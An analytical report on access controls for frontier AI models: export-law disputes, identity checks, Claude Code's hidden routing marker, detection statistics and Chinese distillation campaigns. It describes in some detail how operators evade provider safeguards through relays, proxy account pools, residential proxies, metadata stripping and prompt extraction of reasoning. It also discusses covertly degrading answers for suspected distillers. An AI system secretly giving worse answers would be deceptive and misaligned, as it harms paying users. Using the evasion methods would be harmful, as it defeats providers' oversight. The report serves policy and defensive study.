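The outcome of the legal dispute depends on what Anthropic transfers when a foreign user sends a prompt. The user receives text, while the weights and source code stay on the provider's machines. The export rules treat a transfer to a foreign person inside the United States as an export only if the company has released "technology" or source code.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this makes the order hard to justify. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Mayer Brown adds that BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software through the cloud is not an export, and that industry has relied on those opinions since.

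The government's best reply is that access reveals part of the technology if a laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it enough questions, a process called distillation. *Harvard Law Review* answers with a comparison to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The rules don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

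The comparison works well for ordinary users, who don't intend to distil anything. It is weaker for a laboratory that has already collected millions of answers, because extraction is then no longer just theoretical. It also applies only inside the country, because sending object code abroad can still be an export. But if distillation were the reason for the order, requiring a licence for large-scale users would have addressed it without shutting out ordinary users, such as a Canadian lawyer who wanted a contract summarised.

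Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another theory, in which individual answers count as technology. An answer containing information necessary to build a controlled weapon, for example, would clearly reach the user, so this theory avoids the question of whether anyone released the model. But the letter named the two models rather than any kind of answer, and most answers would not help anyone build a controlled item.

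In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans also questioned how the government issued the order, asking whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires for controls on emerging technology. When asked a similar question in July, Kessler said that is-informed letters don't need the interagency review that licence applications go through. That explains the usual practice for such letters, but not why the department could skip public notice when it also relied on the statute's emerging-technology power.

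No court has settled any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. It sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order cancelled (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Spencer Fane represented Legion, so the firm's criticism of the order comes from one side of the dispute.

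The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority to require licences for remote use of controlled items, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that BIS doesn't already have that power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS itself had pushed for the bill. A department may ask Congress to confirm a power it believes it has, so the bill doesn't prove that BIS lacks the power, but it makes the June order harder to defend.

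### The law on customer checks

As of early December 2026, US law did not generally require AI providers to verify their customers' identity. Providers still have to avoid dealing with people under sanctions, which in practice means screening names. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme under which developers may show the government their strongest models up to 30 days before release and agree on "trusted partners" for early access. The order disclaimed any mandatory licensing, but Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate, so a developer might reasonably doubt how voluntary the scheme is. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved customers when the government asked.

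The November rule on computing power is the closest thing to a legal requirement for customer checks. Chinese companies couldn't buy the most advanced American chips, but many rented them in data centres in South-East Asia. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to a company that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China or certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also applies when the data centre's direct customer trains or provides models for a restricted company.

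The rule could therefore affect a firm that runs a large AI service for a Chinese group in Malaysia. It would hardly affect a relay, whose customers each use a tiny fraction of that computing power. It also does not resolve the dispute over Fable 5, because BIS based the new control on what companies do with chips after export, and using Claude on a server in Virginia may not involve any exported chip.

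BIS has also claimed that its 2023 rules already prohibited this kind of rental. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that this would surprise many companies, since those rules didn't expressly cover computing sold as a service. If BIS can read an old rule that way, providers of hosted models can't be sure that its older opinions on cloud software will protect them.

Several bills would change the position, though most of them concern computing power or dangerous models rather than customers' identity:

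- The Cloud Security Act would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026). A provider that found a relay could pass on what it knew, but would have no duty to look for one.
- A revised AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, along with remote access to them. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that lawmakers were trying to add parts of it to the annual defence bill.
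- The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Such a power would give an order like June's a basis outside export law, but the department would have to meet a much stricter test than it did then.
- A Senate draft would also let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September.

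Bills that Congress doesn't pass before the new session begins in January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump can veto what they pass.

### Whether higher costs reduce leakage

Qian argues that blocking access rarely stops determined users but raises the price, which rewards anyone who can get around the block. For example, phone checks created a market in foreign numbers, and selfie checks created one in recruited faces. An obvious objection is that those faces cost money, and relays must absorb that cost or pass it on to customers, some of whom will give up.

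The effect of the extra cost depends on where the relay gets its accounts. Qian mentions that sellers in Cambodia and Kenya offered iris scans for the identity project Worldcoin for less than $30. The table adds $30 per account to an operator's costs. It is based on the assumption that a $200 monthly plan yields $4,000 of usage at official prices if the account stays open all month. The standard relay price is about 14 cents per dollar of usage.

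| Source of the account | Cost per dollar of usage, no identity needed | With a $30 identity |
|---|---|---|
| $5 of free credit | Near zero | $6.00 |
| Plan bought with a stolen card, closed after 3 days | Near zero | 7.5 cents |
| Paid plan, closed after 10 days | 15 cents | 17 cents |
| Paid plan, open all month | 5 cents | 6 cents |

An identity check on every new account would end the resale of $5 credits, but operators with stolen cards would still make a profit. For a paid plan, closing the account after ten days instead of a month would reduce the operator's profit far more than the check would. The $30 figure for a verified identity may well be too low for Claude, since a recruit also has to show a physical document. But if the plan stays open all month, an identity would have to cost about $360, 12 times as much, before the relay lost money at the standard price.

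Higher prices also deter some buyers more than others. A student might stop buying at 50 cents per dollar of usage, while a laboratory that wants training data or a criminal planning a lucrative attack would probably pay the full official price or more. So identity checks could greatly reduce the number of unintended users without much reducing the harm that worries governments. They would still make it harder for a laboratory to open thousands of accounts, because it would need thousands of willing people.

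Records of relay prices from before and after April 2026 would help settle the argument. If identity checks work, verified accounts should have become more expensive, and relays should have raised their prices or lost traffic. Stable prices would support Qian's view, unless the relays had replaced Claude with cheaper models, so researchers would also have to test whether the answers came from Claude.

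Anthropic could learn more by asking a random half of new accounts for identification and comparing how many from each half later appeared in relay pools. The test purchases described earlier would help to find those accounts. Anthropic would also need to count the honest customers who abandoned the check, and find out whether the remaining relays served students or the laboratories and criminals the controls are meant to stop.

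## Anthropic's hidden marker and other ways to recognise resold traffic

An identity check covers only the person who opens an account, so a provider has to look at the requests to learn who uses the account afterwards. In 2026 Anthropic tried to make this easier by hiding a marker in text that its own program sent.

Two developers revealed the marker at the end of June. According to KOCPC, a Reddit user, LegitMichel777, took apart Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, after noticing that one of its features stopped working behind a proxy. Thereallo (2026) inspected the program for privacy reasons and published the relevant code on 30 June in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*.

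### What the date line recorded

Claude Code puts a system prompt, which contains standing instructions and background facts, in front of each request. One line gives the date, for example "Today's date is 2026-06-30." If a user had set Claude Code to send requests to a server other than Anthropic's, the program could change the punctuation of that line. It did not change the line for users who connected to Anthropic directly.

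If the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi, the program replaced the hyphens in the date with slashes. It also compared the server's address with lists of 147 internet domains and 11 keywords, and based on the result chose one of four apostrophes that look almost the same on screen.

| Server's address | Apostrophe in "Today's" |
|---|---|
| On neither list | Ordinary straight apostrophe |
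| Matches a listed domain | Curly apostrophe |
| Contains a listed keyword | A letter-like apostrophe used in phonetic spelling |
| Matches both lists | A prime, as used for minutes of arc |

Four apostrophes and two date styles make eight combinations, or three bits of information. The domains belonged to large Chinese companies, such as Baidu and Alibaba, and to many relays. The first entry in the domain list was "cn", which matched every address under China's national domain. The keywords were mostly names of Chinese AI companies and their services. Anthropic had lightly scrambled both lists, so a plain text search of the program would not find them.

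In *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers* (2026), Schmalbach found the code in version 2.1.91 but not in 2.1.90. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026) dates version 2.1.91 to 2 April. Anthropic removed the code in version 2.1.197 on 1 July, according to Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained* (2026), so the marker was in public releases for three months.

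### How a relay carried it to Anthropic

A relay's customer enters the relay's address in Claude Code's settings. Claude Code then writes the prompt, including the date line, on the customer's computer, and the relay forwards it to Anthropic under an account from its pool. The date line therefore carried information from the customer's computer through the relay to Anthropic. It didn't identify the customer or show which of the 147 domains had matched, but it linked the account to probable resale.

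The marker worked only if the relay forwarded the prompt unchanged. Schmalbach did not capture live traffic, and no outsider has shown how many relays left the prompt unchanged. The marker also missed people who reached Anthropic directly through a virtual private network, because they had not changed the server address.

Programmers on Hacker News, a discussion site, wondered why Anthropic would look for "deepseek" in an address. A user who points Claude Code at DeepSeek expects DeepSeek's model to answer, so Anthropic should never receive the request. The keyword makes sense if DeepSeek was passing some requests on to Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) later accused DeepSeek of passing on requests from some Claude Code users, and counted the traffic in July, after Anthropic had removed the marker.

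### Anthropic's account and the objections

Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, wrote on X that the marker was "an experiment we launched in March" to prevent account abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. Shihipar said the team had since introduced stronger measures and had been meaning to remove the marker for a while. The first public release with the code came shortly after March, so the experiment may have begun inside the company.

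A week after the discovery, Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not published a detailed explanation. Outsiders therefore don't know how many accounts the marker exposed, or whether Anthropic banned them, watched them or only counted them.

Most critics objected to the secrecy. Anthropic's release notes didn't mention adding or removing the marker. Thereallo accepted the marker's purpose and called it "not a malicious feature", but pointed out that Claude Code can read files and run commands on a user's computer. Developers who give a program that much access rely on its maker to say what it does, and one hidden function makes the maker's other privacy promises harder to believe.

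The discovery also had consequences in China. Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code at work from 10 July, and *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026) quotes a company memo that cites "back-door risks". Anthropic's ownership rule had probably barred those employees from using Claude anyway. On 8 July a vulnerability database affiliated with China's industry ministry warned of a "security backdoor" that could send users' locations and identity-related identifiers to Anthropic, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*. The marker held only a time zone setting and a rough class of server address, so the warning overstated its contents. The code that Thereallo published could also put the user's email address into the same part of the prompt, but in plain text.

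Thereallo also objected that the marker mostly punished ordinary developers with unusual but legitimate arrangements. Many companies, for example, route their programmers' requests through their own server, called a gateway, to control spending or keep records. Anthropic supports this and publishes instructions for it. The code only partly supports the objection. It checked every custom address, but a company gateway with an unlisted address and a user outside China produced a normal date line. A lawful gateway could still match by accident, though this was probably rare. This could happen if its address ended in .cn, or if someone had named it after minimax, a standard method in game theory and also the name of a Chinese AI company.

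The marker also stopped working as a trap once people knew about it, because a relay could correct the punctuation before forwarding the prompt. Thereallo thought any serious adversary could defeat it easily.

### The case for secrecy

Several programmers on Hacker News thought Anthropic had good reasons to hide the marker. If Claude Code had sent the same information in a labelled field, a relay could have deleted the field or filled in a harmless value. An operator can easily defeat any one hidden signal, but has to find every signal in every new version, and a single customer who updates too early can expose an account. Even a signal that lasts a few months shows the provider where resale is happening. Accounts that the marker had exposed by 30 June remained exposed afterwards.

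These arguments justify hiding how the marker works more than hiding that it exists. Schmalbach suggested that Anthropic could have told users that prompts may include information about how requests are routed. Users would then have known what kind of data they were sending, and relay operators would still have had to find the marker. Such a notice might have prompted some operators to look, but the suppliers Qian describes were already reverse-engineering Claude Code to find changes in its abuse detection.

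A publicly documented signal can also be useful. Anthropic's documentation describes a short block at the start of Claude Code's system prompt that contains the program's version and a fingerprint calculated from the conversation. Anthropic uses the block to attribute requests, and customers can switch it off for most requests if it interferes with a gateway. A relay can delete the block, but the provider can then treat its absence as a reason for caution. According to the documentation, one automatic feature could fail in earlier versions because Anthropic's API declined requests without the block.

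### Signals in ordinary traffic

Providers can also recognise resale from information they already receive. Anthropic says it uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to find accounts that belong to relay networks, though it doesn't publish its criteria.

Misuse often can't be recognised from the prompts alone. In April 2026 a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles. Anthropic found that the studio's instructions read like ordinary role-play and that no single exchange revealed the deception. But most of the studio's Claude accounts came from Chinese relay networks, and Anthropic says it often disrupts such accounts with its general measures against account abuse.

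Each of the likely signals has an innocent explanation.

| Signal | Why resale produces it | Lawful user who looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Many simultaneous sessions on a personal plan | Several customers share the account | A programmer running several coding agents at once |
| Use around the clock | Customers keep different hours | Someone who leaves an agent working overnight |
| Mixed languages and unrelated projects | The customers don't know one another | A translator, or a freelance programmer with many clients |
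| One payment card behind many accounts | A merchant opened the accounts in bulk | A small company paying for each employee's plan |
| Requests from a data centre | The relay runs on a rented server | A developer who works on a rented cloud computer |
| An address on a list of known relays | The server runs relay software | Someone using that software for their own accounts, or the address's next tenant |

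Simultaneous sessions suggest resale only on personal plans, since one business key may lawfully serve many people. The times of day when an account is active may be more useful than constant activity. If most of a relay's customers live in China, activity on its accounts will drop during the night in Beijing, which is daytime in Ohio. That would be odd for an account with an Ohio billing address, although a night-shift worker there would show a similar pattern.

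The relays serve many kinds of customers, so one account might handle a thesis on soil chemistry, a payroll program and a mobile game in the same afternoon. To notice this mix, the provider has to analyse the text of requests over time, which it can't do for customers with zero data retention.

An account's total usage is a fairly weak sign of resale. At the peak of a campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or fewer than 860 per account. One programmer running two busy coding agents might produce about as many.

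Operators can also suppress the signals that depend on payment and location. Anthropic reports that one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts in the same campaign used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies. A virtual card gives each account its own card number, and a residential proxy hides the data-centre address, so the account doesn't match a list of relays such as Team Cymru's. Careful operators therefore look more normal than some lawful customers.

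Comparing accounts can reveal patterns that no single account shows. gu-log (2026) lists synchronised traffic, shared payment methods and coordinated timing as the signs that Anthropic reported in February 2026 after finding several distillation campaigns. A freelancer may work at night and on many projects, but has no reason to start and stop at the same moments as 200 strangers. Employees on a shared company schedule, however, might start and stop together.

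### Why a good detector flags so many lawful accounts

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1%, or 10,000, are resold. A detector flags 90% of the resold accounts and 1% of the lawful ones. It therefore flags 9,000 resold accounts and 9,900 of the 990,000 lawful accounts, so more than half of the flagged accounts are lawful despite the detector's low error rate on lawful accounts.

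The chance that a flagged account is resold can be written as:

P(resold | flagged) = (0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.476

The share of flagged accounts that are actually resold depends heavily on how common resale is. It would be 8% if 0.1% of all accounts were resold, and 91% if 10% were. Nobody outside the providers knows how common resale is, and it surely varies between groups of customers, so a flag on a week-old account with a disposable email address deserves more weight than one on a university's five-year-old account.

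Requiring a second signal greatly reduces wrongful flags if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Suppose the second signal is equally accurate and the provider acts only when both appear. Among the accounts the first signal flagged, the second also flags 90% of the 9,000 resold ones, or 8,100, and 1% of the 9,900 lawful ones, or 99. Nearly 99% of the accounts flagged by both signals are therefore resold.

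The same calculation is simpler with odds. Before any test, the odds that an account is resold are 1 to 99. Each signal is 90 times as likely to appear on a resold account as on a lawful one, so it multiplies the odds by 90. After one signal the odds are 90 to 99, and after two they are 8,100 to 99, or about 82 to 1.

Many of the signals in ordinary traffic are not independent. A developer who runs ten agents overnight on a rented cloud computer has simultaneous sessions, round-the-clock use and a data-centre address, all for the same innocent reason. The next table shows what happens if some of the 9,900 lawful accounts that the first signal flags are more likely than others to set off the second.

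| Rule | Resold accounts flagged | Lawful accounts flagged | Share resold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| Two independent signals | 8,100 | 99 | 99% |
| Second signal also flags 10% of the lawful accounts | 8,100 | 990 | 89% |
| Second signal also flags half of them | 8,100 | 4,950 | 62% |

A provider gains more by combining different kinds of evidence, such as unusual hours and a payment card shared with strangers, than by adding a third measure of heavy use. This may be why the hidden marker appealed to Anthropic. A developer who works at night on a cloud computer has no particular reason to point Claude Code at a known relay, so the marker's errors would have been largely unrelated to those of the traffic signals. A test purchase that traces a relay's request to a particular account is even better evidence.

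The pair of signals also misses more resold accounts than the single signal, 1,900 compared with 1,000. Repeating a test increases the number of lawful customers wrongly flagged. If a detector ran every month and its errors were independent each time, it would wrongly flag about 11% of lawful customers at least once in a year. In practice it would flag many of the same unusual customers repeatedly, so fewer people would be affected but their experience would be worse.

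### Bans, appeals and milder responses

If the provider banned every account that showed one signal, it would close 9,000 resold accounts and 9,900 lawful ones. The lawful customers would suffer more, because a relay can move its customers to another account within minutes, while a programmer who loses access in the middle of a project has to stop working or find another tool.

Appeals can correct some of these mistakes, but they take time, and resellers can appeal too. Suppose 80% of the wrongly banned customers appeal, but only 20% of the resellers do, because replacing an account is often cheaper. Reviewers then receive 7,920 appeals from lawful customers and 1,800 from resellers. At 15 minutes each, these take about 2,400 hours to review, and a reviewer who assumed an appellant was lying would usually be wrong. With two independent signals, at most 99 lawful customers would need to appeal,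 and staff could review each case properly.

A single signal is a better reason for a limited or reversible step. The provider could cap simultaneous sessions on a personal plan, which would inconvenience a few heavy users but hurt an operator who divides the plan among many people. A temporary limit on total use would work similarly. At the standard relay price, an operator must resell about $1,400 of use from a $200 plan to break even, so a $1,000 limit would make the account lose money. The lawful developer with ten agents would also reach that limit and should be able to have it lifted.

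When Anthropic detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require the user to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. If 5% of the 9,900 wrongly flagged customers couldn't pass, for instance because they lacked an accepted document, 495 would lose their accounts instead of all 9,900. Some resellers would pass by paying a recruit to complete the check, so accounts that pass should regain access but still be monitored.

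Some commenters on Hacker News suggested that Anthropic might secretly give flagged users worse answers, which would spoil the data that a distiller collects. At a 48% success rate, this would affect more lawful customers than resellers. Those customers couldn't appeal, because they wouldn't know it had happened. They would still pay full price, which one commenter called fraud.

Even with strong evidence, a provider may have reason to delay a ban, because banning each resold account as soon as it appears shows the operator which behaviour led to the ban. Anthropic says it tries to attribute suspicious activity to a particular organisation and then act against the whole network, rather than banning relay accounts one by one. The resale continues during the investigation, and the eventual ban can miss part of the network. When Anthropic banned the pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributes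 to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

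## Distillation campaigns run through proxy accounts

A laboratory that trains a model on Claude's answers needs many of them, but it can spread its requests over so many accounts that none looks unusual. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese laboratories, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

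| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it sought | How Anthropic linked the traffic to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for other answers, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, image understanding | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
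| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, coordination of tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

### What the laboratories collected

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what each laboratory gained. Besides collecting answers for its own model to imitate, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers to a problem, and training makes the highly graded ones more likely, so a good grader is valuable even if it returns only a number. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that any model can check a sum, but only a very capable one can judge whether a large program still works after translation into another programming language.

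DeepSeek's prompts also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Many American developers hide their models' reasoning because a competitor can use it to teach a model how to solve a problem as well as what the solution is. The reconstruction may differ from the reasoning Claude used, but it can still serve as a worked example. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning too.

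A few thousand answers can be enough to distill a model for a narrow purpose. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters story based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, the smallest total in Anthropic's report, were 30 times the number of answers selected for this project.

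CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. It compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens of examples that DeepSeek is thought to have used in one stage of training its R1 model. An equal split would give each laboratory 8 to 21 times as many tokens as the R1 examples, which is less than the "orders of magnitude" CNAS claims. The split was also far from equal. Assuming the same number of tokens per exchange, MiniMax collected about 120 to 325 billion tokens and DeepSeek only 1.4 to 3.8 billion, less than the R1 examples.

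### The strength of the attribution

Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence by matching network addresses, metadata and infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Ordinary relay customers also rush to try new models, so the switch is weak evidence of distillation unless the prompts also look like part of a training project.

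Linking an account to a laboratory's employee doesn't show what the employee was doing. A Moonshot engineer who used Claude through a relay to fix a program would break Anthropic's rules without distilling anything. The evidence of purpose is in the prompts, but Anthropic published only one approximate example of them. Outsiders therefore can't check the totals, which come from a competitor of all three companies.

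Other companies reported similar activity that month. Just Security notes that OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts to extract reasoning from Gemini, but did not say who was responsible. So there is good evidence that the practice exists, but the figures for each laboratory come from Anthropic alone.

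### Why a limit on each account fails

Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts average about 667 per account. A programmer whose coding agent makes 500 requests a day would exceed that average on the second day.

Anthropic didn't report how long the three campaigns lasted, but it gave dates for a later one. In a June letter to American lawmakers, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. According to Uren, they used more than 25,000 accounts. That averages about 1,150 exchanges per account, and 640,000 a day across the campaign. The table shows how many accounts an operator would need to sustain that daily rate under different daily limits, and how each limit would affect the programmer.

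| Daily limit per account | Accounts needed | Share of the programmer's 500 requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 640 | 100% |
| 500 | 1,280 | 100% |
| 100 | 6,400 | 20% |
| 32 | 20,000 | 6% |

Even the lowest limit might not stop a large relay. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A limit makes a campaign more expensive because the operator has to obtain and replace more accounts, but it would restrict honest customers long before a network of that size ran out of capacity.

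Moonshot spread its 3.4 million exchanges over hundreds of accounts. The average would be 17,000 exchanges per account if there were 200 accounts and about 3,800 if there were 900, which is roughly six to 25 times the average across the three campaigns. A per-account limit would therefore have hindered Moonshot more. But Moonshot used several types of account and reached Claude by different routes, which Anthropic says made it harder to see that the accounts belonged together.

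### Finding the group behind the accounts

In Anthropic's sample prompt, the user tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its conclusions with "complete and transparent reasoning". Any business might send such a prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

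Anthropic has built tools to find coordinated accounts but hasn't published their design. A provider could do it roughly like this:

1. Remove the parts of each prompt that vary, such as the data to be analysed, so that only the template remains.
2. List the accounts that send each template. Set aside templates that many unrelated customers use, such as the standard instructions that Claude Code adds to every request.
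3. Look for accounts on a list that start, stop or change models together.
4. Check whether those accounts share payment methods or registration details.
5. Add up the group's requests and judge them as if they came from one customer.

An account that sends 25 requests a day is unremarkable, but 800 such accounts send 20,000 a day between them. If nearly all of them follow one template and stop within the same minute, they are probably coordinated. DeepSeek's accounts showed this kind of coordination. Anthropic thought DeepSeek was balancing the load across accounts, which lets more requests through and keeps each account's use low.

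The network of more than 20,000 accounts was harder to recognise because it mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. If each account sent 25 requests a day, two from a laboratory and 23 from students and programmers, its hours, languages and subjects would mostly reflect the other customers. The laboratory's prompts would still add up to more than 40,000 a day across the network, and a provider could find them by grouping requests that share a template. As CNAS explains, a relay can replace a customer's identity and network address, but it can't hide the prompt, because the model has to receive it.

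Mixing traffic also makes campaigns hard to measure. In this example the network sends 500,000 requests a day, so a provider that attributed all of them to the laboratory would overstate the campaign's size by a factor of 12.5. Anthropic doesn't explain how it separated the two kinds of traffic when it counted 16 million exchanges.

Sorting by template would fail if a laboratory bought a relay's logs instead of sending its own prompts, because the logs would contain ordinary customers' real work and nothing designed for training. Uren treats the sale of logs to Chinese model makers as an established part of the trade, whereas Qian calls systematic sales unverified. If such sales are common, the provider has to find the relay, because the prompts won't identify the laboratory.

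### From three companies to six

The White House took up the accusation on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by mostly Chinese actors. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios planned to share intelligence with American AI companies and help them develop defences. In its June letter, Anthropic called Alibaba's campaign "brazen" because it came just weeks after this commitment. By Anthropic's dates, the campaign began the day before the memo, although nearly all of it came afterwards.

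On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory, AA26-251A. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and described distillation as the core of their development strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* highlights the agencies' careful wording that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed them.

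According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies also said that StepFun pooled its employees' accounts and balanced sessions among them. MiniMax tried to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product, perhaps to make its answers easier to reuse. Some operators automatically removed identifying metadata from requests, which would weaken the kind of evidence Anthropic had used to trace accounts to DeepSeek's researchers and Moonshot's senior staff.

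DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, before Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Grok 4 existed. The agencies listed those three models among DeepSeek's distillation targets and wrote that the distillation fed the training of V3 and R1, but the three models' answers could only have gone into later versions. The agencies also said that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. For the original V3, that data would have to have come from older models, such as the GPT-4 variants on the same list.

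The agencies said Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it released on 16 July. By then, Fable 5 had been available for only about 18 days, three in June before Anthropic switched it off and 15 in July. That might be long enough to refine a nearly finished model, but hardly long enough to build one. Anthropic reported in September that one distillation case had involved its Fable or Mythos class of models.

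In September, Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, about 12 times its February total, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The later total covers more companies, and the increase may also partly reflect better detection.

### Sharing indicators between companies

A laboratory can send some of its requests to OpenAI directly and others through Microsoft Azure or Amazon Web Services, so that no single company sees the whole campaign. The agencies therefore asked model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators to exchange information. Anthropic says it already shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities.

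CNAS divides the useful evidence into four kinds: what users request in their prompts, who holds the account, where the requests come from, and how the account is used over time. A developer sees nearly all of this on its own API, but may see little when customers use a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock. An aggregator may know which customer sent a request that looks anonymous to everyone else, but it has no obligation to disclose the customer's identity.

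Concerns about antitrust law and the Stored Communications Act slow the exchange. Antitrust authorities can become suspicious when competitors cooperate, and the act restricts what a provider may disclose about its customers' messages and records. The act lets a provider make disclosures to protect its own rights or property, but CNAS says the law is unsettled on whether this exception covers sharing across a whole industry. CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to state that companies may share account indicators, network origins and patterns of behaviour.

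CNAS also proposes a shared database of hashed prompts, modelled on one that technology companies use to remove terrorist material. A hash is a short string calculated from a text. Two companies that receive the same prompt get the same hash, so they can find the match without sharing the prompt itself. But an ordinary hash changes completely if one word changes, and distillers vary their wording. The companies would have to hash the template the prompts share, or use a method that gives similar strings for similar texts. They would also have to exclude widely copied prompts, which would otherwise link thousands of unrelated users.

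The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had already begun to share information among its members when CNAS wrote in June. SecureWorld overlooks this when it writes that competing laboratories have no established mechanism for such sharing. But xAI, the developer of Grok, was not then a member, and CNAS wanted the forum to admit it and to let aggregators take part in work on distillation.

### Altering answers without telling the customer

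Most of the agencies' advice extends existing monitoring. For example, providers should watch for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum use, and compare timing across accounts. The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, to make them less useful for training. A provider could shorten the model's reasoning, reach the correct answer by another route, or vary the style. It would not tell the account holder, because a distiller who knew would switch accounts.

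Some of these changes hurt honest users more than others do. A customer who only needs the right answer loses little if the model reaches it by another correct route, but shallower reasoning is likely to cause mistakes on the hard problems that people pay a strong model to solve.

eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) notes that large business workloads can produce some of the same signals as distillation, so high volume alone doesn't prove distillation. For example, a company that uses Claude to mark 50,000 exam essays against fixed criteria would send repetitive prompts asking for grades, much like DeepSeek's. If shorter reasoning raised the share of wrong marks from 2% to 4%, another 1,000 students would get the wrong mark, and the company would probably blame its own software.

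The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any change. Such notice would protect only those whom the provider recognises. A student who tests Claude from an ordinary account could unknowingly publish results for an altered model. An auditor who compared a relay with the official API might also wrongly accuse the relay of substituting another model when the provider had changed the answers.

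Distillers may be better than honest customers at noticing the change. The agencies found that some operators already check whether a provider has altered its model. Operators could send the same questions through a suspected account and a fresh one, then compare the answers using the statistical tests that auditors use on relays, a check few businesses would think to run.

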